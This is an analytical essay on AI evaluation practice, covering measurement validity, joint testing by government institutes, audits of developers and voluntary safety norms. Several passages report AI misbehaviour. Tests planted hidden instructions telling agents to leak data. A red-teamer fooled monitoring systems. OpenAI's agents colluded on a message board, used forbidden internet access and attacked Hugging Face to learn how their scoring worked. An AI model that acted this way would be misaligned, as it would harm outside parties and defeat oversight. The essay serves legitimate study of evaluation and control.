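**Researchers should keep refining what they measure.** Early thermometers gave different readings, and their makers had to find a liquid that behaved consistently. Scientists then used better thermometers to learn more about temperature itself. "Misinformation" needs similar work because it combines several things that have to be measured differently. An evaluator can find false statements by checking a model's answers. Learning whether anyone believes them requires experiments with people, and learning how they spread requires a study of the wider system.

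**Testing needs institutions and money.** In 2022 Stanford researchers ran HELM, a broad set of tests, on 30 models. They paid $38,000 to use commercial models, even though Anthropic and Microsoft provided theirs for free, and needed 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Researchers could run many older language tests on a laptop in a few hours.

Social scientists can help with the second demand because they have long tried to measure vague concepts such as democracy. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should adopt social scientists' methods, partly because this would let people without technical training join debates about what a test should measure.

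*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas, 2024) sets out a procedure based on political science. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The evaluator first defines dangerous advice more precisely, for example as advice that would lead a patient to delay urgent treatment. She then writes instructions for recognising such advice, and doctors apply them to real answers.

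Chouldechova and colleagues would have her define the context and the metric just as carefully. The context might be patients describing their own symptoms late at night, and the metric might be the average rate of dangerous advice or the rate for the group that fares worst. If two hospitals get different results, they can compare these choices to see where they differed.

Comparing a test's predictions with real outcomes is a good answer to the sceptics for common harms, because hospitals can check the predictions against what happens to patients. It works less well for catastrophes, which are too rare, so evaluators have to rely on near misses and indirect evidence, such as how much a model helps with one step towards causing a catastrophe.

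### Shared software, reports and benchmarks

Some of this work is already under way. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives away software called Inspect, which divides an evaluation into a set of tasks, a method for getting the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. Inspect also logs what the model did. Another team can run the same evaluation on a different model, or change one part and see the effect. Singapore's institute uses a similar program called Moonshot.

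HELM was an earlier attempt to get comparable results. It found that developers had tested the 30 models it covered on an average of only about 18 per cent of its core scenarios, and that some prominent models had no scenario in common. It then ran all 30 on nearly all of the scenarios under the same conditions. This makes the models easier to compare, but the comparison can still mislead if a scenario is a poor guide to real use.

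Reporting standards address a different problem. A system card may give a score without enough detail to interpret it. In 2025, after consulting 23 experts, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under STREAM, developers would report which danger a test relates to, how they graded the answers, which model version they tested, how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, and how well people do on the same test. STREAM complements AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which mostly covers the evaluator's working conditions.

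Neither standard improves a weak test, but both let readers see more of its weaknesses. If a card states that a model scored 60 per cent on a biology test, readers may be reassured until they learn that experts average 40 per cent.

Evaluators can't always publish everything, because some material could be misused and future models could learn published test questions in training. Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency but would withhold material such as test questions about weapons and methods for getting around safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

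MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs performance tests for AI hardware, publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Its prompts are designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, including violent crime and self-harm, and the consortium keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Each system gets a grade from "poor" to "excellent". A "good" grade means roughly that the system gave as many harmful answers as a set of reference models, so it compares a product with others without showing whether it is safe enough.

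### Three institutes test the same model

For tests to support a norm, different evaluators should get similar results for the same model. An international network of government institutes, formed in November 2024, ran a small experiment on this before its first meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, and the network published the results (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

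The American institute also ran a test in 14 languages, but the comparison between teams came from two well-known benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 consists of questions about passages, including some that can't be answered from the passage. The network knew that both were probably too easy for leading models, but used them because it wanted to study the process of joint testing rather than the model.

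| Institute | Maths: correct answers (%) | Reading: F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall *R* (how much of the right answer it includes), using the formula 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The maths results at first differed by 6.5 percentage points, although all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. A program that misses a correct answer lowers the model's score. Once the teams fixed these problems, their results fell within two points of each other.

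The reading results differed by more than nine points, although in this case no team had made a mistake. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt and asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two gave it basic instructions. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what a casual user might get. If a rule had required a score of 80, the model would have passed on the American team's test and failed on the British team's.

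The experiment partly supports both sides. Three expert teams disagreed about an easy test of a public model, which should worry anyone who relies on a single result from a hurried evaluation. But they found out why within weeks, because each team had recorded its choices and was willing to share its code. Evaluators who work under confidentiality agreements with competing companies may not be able to share theirs.

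### Harder tests with agents

The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents that use software tools. In one part, Singapore led tests in nine languages of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some tasks asked for something harmful, while others looked innocent but required the agent to read a file containing hidden instructions to send out private data or money. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, explain that the tools were simulated, which prevented real damage but made the tests less realistic.

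Two other AI models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked the verdicts. The two judges disagreed with the people in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. For most languages the judges were too lenient, because they missed nuances and contradictions in what the agents did. Evaluators increasingly use models as judges because people can't read thousands of transcripts, so errors like these could make many safety results look better than they should.

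The agents also did much worse than models had in an earlier exercise based on conversation. Their best pass rate for any combination of model and type of risk was about 60 to 70 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent in conversation. UK AISI warns that the two exercises used different models and tasks, but the gap is some evidence for the sceptics' second premise, since a developer that had tested only conversations might have launched an agent with far too much confidence.

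In the cybersecurity part, three teams tested two models on hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time and giving each model ten attempts at each task. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made little difference overall. The choice of benchmark mattered most, because one set of tasks was much harder than the other.

Seah and colleagues tested two models repeatedly on one benchmark. One model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did this on 39. A single attempt at each task would therefore have given a rather arbitrary picture of what either model could do. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The 89 per cent figure is more relevant to a hacker who can keep trying, and the 20 per cent figure to a company that needs the model to work first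 time.

The test environments also had bugs. UK AISI reports that the models ran into them in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The models could still have solved those tasks another way, but the bugs may have made them look less capable than they were. In a test of dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is more worrying than overestimating it.

### Guidance from governments

The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and in July 2026 it published its first guide for third-party evaluators. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, inspect the questions by hand where possible, and check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgment.

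The guide also helps with the disagreement over how to read scores. Evaluators should always mark answers the same way, but they may need different prompts for different models to find out the most each can do. They should record every prompt change and its effect on the results. With such records, the British and American teams could have published both scores and explained what each meant.

The NAAIMES guide covers only part of what a safety norm would need. It deals mainly with automated tests of what models can do, using existing benchmarks. It leaves out red teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. NAAIMES plans to work on agents next.

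NIST's January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary. Researchers at Princeton University responded that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. For example, if an agent books the right flight nine times out of ten, its owner may care more about the one wrong booking than about the good average.

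NIST has also worked on measuring the uncertainty in benchmark scores, which are often reported without a margin of error even when the benchmark is small. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult science questions. If a model answers 80 per cent correctly, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198, or about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval is roughly 74 to 86 per cent. Another model that scores 83 per cent may therefore be no better. In a separate report, NIST applied statistical models that can account for differences in question difficulty to results from 22 leading AI models, and found that these methods often measured the uncertainty more precisely.

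In July 2026, NIST also launched a programme in which developers can submit models for testing on data they have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that this should stop developers from fitting their models to known tests. The programme starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so for now it will provide little evidence about deception or cyberattacks. NIST warned against assuming that the early results predict performance in general.

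Evaluators still disagree about some basic matters. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, network members agreed that evaluators should state their purpose in advance and report uncertainty. They did not settle how flexible report templates should be or how to test a complete system rather than just a model, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

### Crash tests and the cars built to pass them

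In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without crash tests or even an agreed definition of a car. The history of crash tests suggests how a shared test can be useful even when it is not yet a good one.

In 1979 the US government began publishing the results of driving new cars straight into a solid wall at 35 miles per hour, with dummies that recorded the forces on the head and chest. The test was crude, because many real crashes involve only part of a car's front, and it didn't measure side impacts. But every car took the same test, so buyers could compare the results.

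Better tests followed as researchers studied real accidents. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, started crashing cars with only 40 per cent of the front hitting the barrier. In 2012 it added a test with 25 per cent, which resembles clipping a tree or a pole. Only three of the first 11 cars tested did acceptably or better, even though all 11 were luxury models. Weidinger and colleagues note that in Europe the idea of a safe car later expanded to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists.

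Manufacturers strengthened their cars in response to the 2012 test, but some did so mainly on the driver's side, where the test struck. In 2016 the IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings on that test and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. The institute started rating the passenger's side the following year, and manufacturers improved that side too.

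A carmaker may need years to redesign a car's frame to do well in a crash test, whereas an AI developer can train a model on a public benchmark in weeks. This is a strong reason to keep test questions secret and replace them often. But secrecy doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested and behaving better as a result, which a car in a crash test can't do.

Crash researchers could also check their ratings against records of fatal accidents. The IIHS did this and found that drivers of cars rated good in the 1995 test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The sceptics' first premise requires this kind of evidence, which came only after the test had been in public use for years.

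This history is therefore a reason not to wait for perfect tests before forming any norm. But a rating became trustworthy only after researchers had compared it with real accidents, so it matters which norm comes first. Developers could already expect one another to explain how they tested a model, admit the uncertainty in their results and let others repeat the tests. A norm that a model must reach a certain score is harder to defend until somebody has shown that models with better scores cause less harm. To show this, AI researchers would need incident records as complete as those police and hospitals keep of car crashes.

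## Whether outside findings change what developers do

All five views assume that developers behave differently once outsiders have examined them. Supporters can point to companies that improved after criticism, but companies also improve for their own reasons. Good evidence would show a change that came after the finding, was larger at the companies outsiders examined than at similar ones they didn't examine, and lasted.

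Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines in 20 per cent of cases, and three months later the rate is 5 per cent. If rival chatbots not covered by the report improved just as much, better training methods are a more likely explanation than the report. If the rate is back at 20 per cent a year later, the developer probably corrected the examples in the report without fixing the cause.

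### An early test with face-analysis software

The clearest early test predates generative AI. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Their project, Gender Shades, used pictures of members of parliament, with fairly even numbers of men and women and of darker- and lighter-skinned people. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

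Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in 2019. They added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered. The table shows the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

| Company | In the 2017 audit? | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
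| Megvii | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers notified it, and the other two audited companies took about six months. According to Biometric Update, Buolamwini argued that the improvements ruled out physics as the main cause of the errors. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that the audit led to the changes than the timing alone.

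The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had run the test on their products in 2017. Those products might have improved just as much from a worse start. The follow-up also came only six months after publication, so it couldn't show whether the gains would last.

The companies may also have fixed only what the audit measured, as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that a crash test struck. The researchers hadn't shared their photographs, but their paper explained how to assemble a similar set. A later American government study tested 189 face-recognition programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

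Still, this is fairly good evidence that an outside audit can change a product. The conditions were favourable, because each company learned which groups of people its product got wrong most often, and a more accurate product is easier to sell.

### Three editions of a transparency index

Companies have less commercial reason to tell the public how they build their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much they disclose. It scores each company on 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The researchers notified companies before publishing the first results and invited them to reply publicly, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

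Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compare the first three editions.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources, searched by the researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies, which could include new disclosures |
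| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own searches for the other six |

The rise in 2024 was partly a direct result of the index. In the reports they wrote for it, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Most of it was about the people who help create training data, the computing power used in training, and how companies enforce their usage policies. Some of it took little effort to disclose, since several companies only had to state that they used no human labour to create data.

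Much of the gain had disappeared by 2025. The 2025 average is hard to compare with earlier ones because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and xAI scored only 14. But adding companies doesn't explain why those already in the index scored lower. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2.

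The new indicators may account for part of those falls. Mistral and Anthropic also sent no report in 2025, so the researchers could credit them only with information the researchers found on their own. Neither problem affects the case of AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company could still do very well on the revised indicators if it wanted to.

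The 2025 edition found companies most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Most companies reported many tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies like these want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, an index may shame the worst performers while giving the largest developers little reason to outdo one another.

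### What developers report about social impact

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, looked more closely at tests of social impact. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. The study covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A report scored 0 on a subject it didn't mention and 3 if it described an evaluation in enough detail for readers to understand it properly.

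Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. The method probably exaggerates this gap. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for each subject, so a paper on bias counted under bias, while a developer's general report could score 0 on any subject it left out. They also scored how detailed the reporting was and did not judge the quality of the tests.

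Changes over time are more useful for judging whether scrutiny works. Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Reporting on bias also declined overall. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release. Outsiders were still studying bias closely, so their attention alone didn't keep Meta reporting in detail.

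The researchers also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One interviewee from a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing about it. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the second answer suggests that criticism can make a company publish less. Developers reported more consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech, and interviewees linked this to fear of reputational damage.

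### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An evaluator can also check a company's reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued in its section on automated research and development that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating such work in any field. In a review published in May, METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion.

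METR objected mainly to a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. It considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and its earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work.

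METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating a field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

METR then wrote a second version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Its verdict was the same, so those changes did not fix the main weakness. METR had also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It agreed with the conclusion of the March version but still found several of the supporting claims weak.

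These reviews only mildly test whether findings change what developers do. METR accepted both conclusions, so it gave Anthropic no reason to restrict a model that customers were already using. It asked for better evidence instead. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds the company noticeably less confident about automated research in its next report, but links this to models becoming too capable for Anthropic's best tests. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of that report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

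Anthropic responded more concretely to METR's three-week test of its monitoring systems. METR says one of its researchers, playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. According to the August blog post, some of the weaknesses were later patched. A weakness in a monitor is easier to fix than a gap in an argument, and it is harder to justify leaving it unfixed.

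### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, and they describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

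The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed the scoring program would also check their method. The investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

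This changed the public explanation of the attack. The Decoder, citing a Hugging Face analysis, had reported that the agents were trying to steal test solutions. OpenAI's report, which drew partly on the outside investigation, still lists looking up solutions as a main cause. But it adds that many agents continued the attack after they had the right flag because of their assumptions about the scoring. Continuing gained them nothing, since OpenAI's version of the test didn't check their method.

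The investigators could not establish how training had produced this behaviour or whether OpenAI's repairs would work, because their agreement with the company excluded both questions. They could not run the main model involved, and they relied on data that OpenAI selected. They estimated that this data covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

The outside researchers' clearest direct effect was on the evidence OpenAI gave them. For their first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work. When the researchers pointed out that this was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196, including some they already had.

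It is harder to tell how much they influenced OpenAI's wider changes. The dates come from their report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access | The warning doesn't reach the leaders who later handle the problem |
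| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload a shared service | Rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
| 16 to 20 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack; OpenAI traces it to its own agents | Pauses research runs in which models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet |
| 29 July to 6 August | Outside investigators make their first two visits | Gives them more data and answers questions |
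| 7 August | OpenAI decides that its Astra model may have critical cyber capabilities | Requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools |
| 15 to 18 August | Investigators make their last visit | Announces new security rules and a two-week pause in some training |
| 26 August | Both reports appear | Describes new training and rules for responding to incidents |

The most important change was probably in monitoring. OpenAI already had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of trouble but hadn't used it on the tests that led to the attack. It now requires monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

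OpenAI also began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Both changes address behaviour that the outside investigators described, but OpenAI's own analysis had found the same problems. Before the attack, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

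### Rival explanations

OpenAI might have made some of these changes anyway. It was already researching monitoring and how to train models to behave as intended, and it attributes the changes to Astra's capabilities as well as the attack. Those capabilities explain why the rules for Astra are stricter, but they don't explain the timing very well. OpenAI paused research runs immediately after the attack, more than two weeks before it reached its conclusion about Astra, so the attack is the most likely cause of the first measures. The investigators came later and may have influenced the training changes, but published sources don't show which changes came from their advice and which from what OpenAI learned on its own.

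Press pressure is harder to separate from the effect of a finding, because findings often influence developers through publicity. Gender Shades named three competitors at once, so each had to worry that the others would improve first. IBM released its new product two weeks after the *New York Times* covered the study, but it had known the results since December and had probably started work before the article appeared. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) places OpenAI's August changes amid growing scrutiny of AI companies. OpenAI faced both a serious breach and bad publicity, and either could have led it to act.

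Fear of regulation probably matters too, and one developer interviewed by Reuel and colleagues named it. In the transparency index, companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. This doesn't show that the code made them more open, because more open companies may be more willing to sign. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects companies are most secretive about, and they suggest that governments consider requiring it.

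### Which findings have moved developers

Developers have responded most clearly when outsiders identified a specific fault that the company could reproduce and fix, such as a high error rate for darker-skinned women or a weakness in a monitor. The fault can also be in a policy. For example, OpenAI extended its promise not to sue researchers after reading a draft of the 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues. A company can point to such a repair, which usually costs much less than delaying a model.

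Larger and more expensive changes came after another company had suffered harm. OpenAI's own staff had seen warning signs in May, but the company paused its research only after the attack in July. Poor communication inside OpenAI explains part of the delay, so the case doesn't prove that the company would have ignored an outside warning. The case is still discouraging for people who hope evaluations will prevent the first serious accident.

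Findings that a company discloses too little, or that its safety argument is weak, have had less effect. A developer can accept such criticism, revise a document and carry on as before. The index led companies to publish more in 2024, but several published less once they had a reason to keep quiet or had lost interest. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey led to a second review, which reached the same verdict.

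There is little evidence yet on whether the 2026 changes will last. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring in its provisional second assessment there, so it could check whether the August rules are still in force and whether they catch the behaviour that OpenAI missed in May.

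## Whether voluntary norms last under competition

A company that monitors its AI agents, as OpenAI now does, uses computing power that a rival can put into a better model. Most other safety practices also take time or money. Sceptics therefore expect companies to drop them under competition, starting with the most expensive.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. Companies usually make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, victims sue and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A catastrophe could also cost more than any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter companies less than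 the full damage warrants.

Competition makes this worse if being first is valuable. Safety testing then becomes a collective action problem, like the prisoner's dilemma over system cards. Each company cuts its testing to keep up with the others, and they all end up in roughly the same position as before but with riskier products. Drug companies also want to launch early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive for drug companies.

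The argument is weaker if being first matters less than people think. Askell and colleagues accept that later companies can sometimes do better by learning from the leader, and they say their analysis covers one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also point out that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else.

### A norm as a repeated game

Developers launch models repeatedly, so a company that breaks a norm must later deal with people who remember the breach. Askell and colleagues think this makes cooperation easier than it would be in a single encounter. A standard calculation from game theory gives the conditions under which repetition is enough to sustain cooperation.

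A company that breaks the norm gains *g* now. With probability *p* somebody detects the breach, and the company then loses *l* in every later period, perhaps because wary customers leave. The company gives the next period a weight of *d*, between 0 and 1, the one after that *d*², and so on. A low *d* means that it cares little about the future. The later losses add up to *dl* + *d*²*l* + *d*³*l* and so on, which equals *dl*/(1 − *d*). The company keeps to the norm if its gain is no larger than the loss it expects:

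*g* ≤ *p* · *d* · *l* / (1 − *d*)

In a made-up example, a developer gains $10 million by skipping an outside test but, if caught, loses $2 million every quarter from then on.

| Weight on the next quarter (*d*) | Total later loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $18 million | About 56 per cent |
| 0.85 | $11.3 million | About 88 per cent |
| 0.8 | $8 million | Even certain detection fails |
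| 0.7 | $4.7 million | Even certain detection fails |

Outside researchers and auditors mainly raise *p*. That can decide whether a patient company keeps to a norm when breaches are hard to see, such as running a test five times and reporting the best result. But it makes no difference to a company with a *d* of 0.7. A developer could easily be that impatient if it believed the next two years would decide who leads the industry, or if it was running out of money. Askell and colleagues also warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single encounter.

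Somebody has to increase the loss to influence an impatient company. If *l* rose from $2 million to $5 million, the total loss at a *d* of 0.7 would be about $11.7 million, and an 86 per cent chance of detection would be enough. Evaluators can help increase the loss by publishing their findings, but only if customers, investors or governments respond.

The calculation treats the loss as fixed, but a company attracts less blame for breaking a norm when its rivals break it too. It also leaves out the possibility that an unpunished breach will weaken the expectations that, on Bicchieri's account, hold a norm together. It treats compliance as all or nothing, though a company can comply partly, for example by publishing a card three weeks late or giving testers four days. Finally, it assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues assume this for much of their paper but don't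 believe it, since many people at AI companies care what their products do.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. They had a strong reason to care about safety at one another's plants, because a second accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

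INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other operators to review each plant about every two years. It gives its findings to the operator's management and doesn't publish them. The operators' mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so an operator with a poor review pays more.

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a plant. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of an operator, and that in one case the commission then ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees studied INPO in detail and considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

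INPO's success is hard to measure because every American nuclear operator belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the commission also tightened its own rules after the accident. But the institute had nearly everything the repeated game requires. Its reviewers worked inside the plants, so they had a good chance of finding problems, and a bad finding could be very expensive. Operators also gained little from neglecting safety, because regulation limited the competition between them.

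AI also has only a few leading companies, and evaluators have begun to work inside two of them. But AI developers compete much harder than electricity companies did. And if an evaluator finds something alarming at an American developer, there is no regulator with the commission's powers to report it to. California's proposed shutdown power would partly fill that gap.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

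The American chemical industry also organised itself after a disaster. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the behaviour of careless ones.

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care and required all its members to join. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it didn't set targets for pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could choose how and by how much. King and Lenox note that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

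Companies assessed their own progress every year and did not need outside verification. The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was partly responsible, since it often limits how far companies in an industry can punish one another.

King and Lenox's study of the programme, published in 2000, covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The data came from the reports American factories must give the government on their emissions of many toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant counted as dirty if it emitted more than that, so large plants didn't look bad just because they were large. The programme had 130 members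 in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that didn't. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to other plants of the same kind. That gap was no longer statistically significant after allowing for fixed differences between companies, but neither analysis gave evidence that membership helped. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about two among members.

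King and Lenox think the programme attracted companies that needed good publicity and let them have it without doing the work. All members looked alike from outside, which made the worst polluters harder to identify. AI safety pledges could have the same effect if companies get credit for signing and nobody checks what they do next.

Members may have looked worse in the study because they reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, and they may have made progress on matters the researchers didn't measure, such as accidents. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Lenox attributed the long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

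The association later strengthened the programme, and by 2002 it had added mandatory security rules with third-party verification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes King's research and cites a federal report that credits the study with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. King adds that the more effective programmes in other industries often have third parties check compliance, and that they use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

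### How companies kept their White House promises

AI companies made their best-known voluntary promises at the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the records of all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses external red teams, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

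The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60 per cent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

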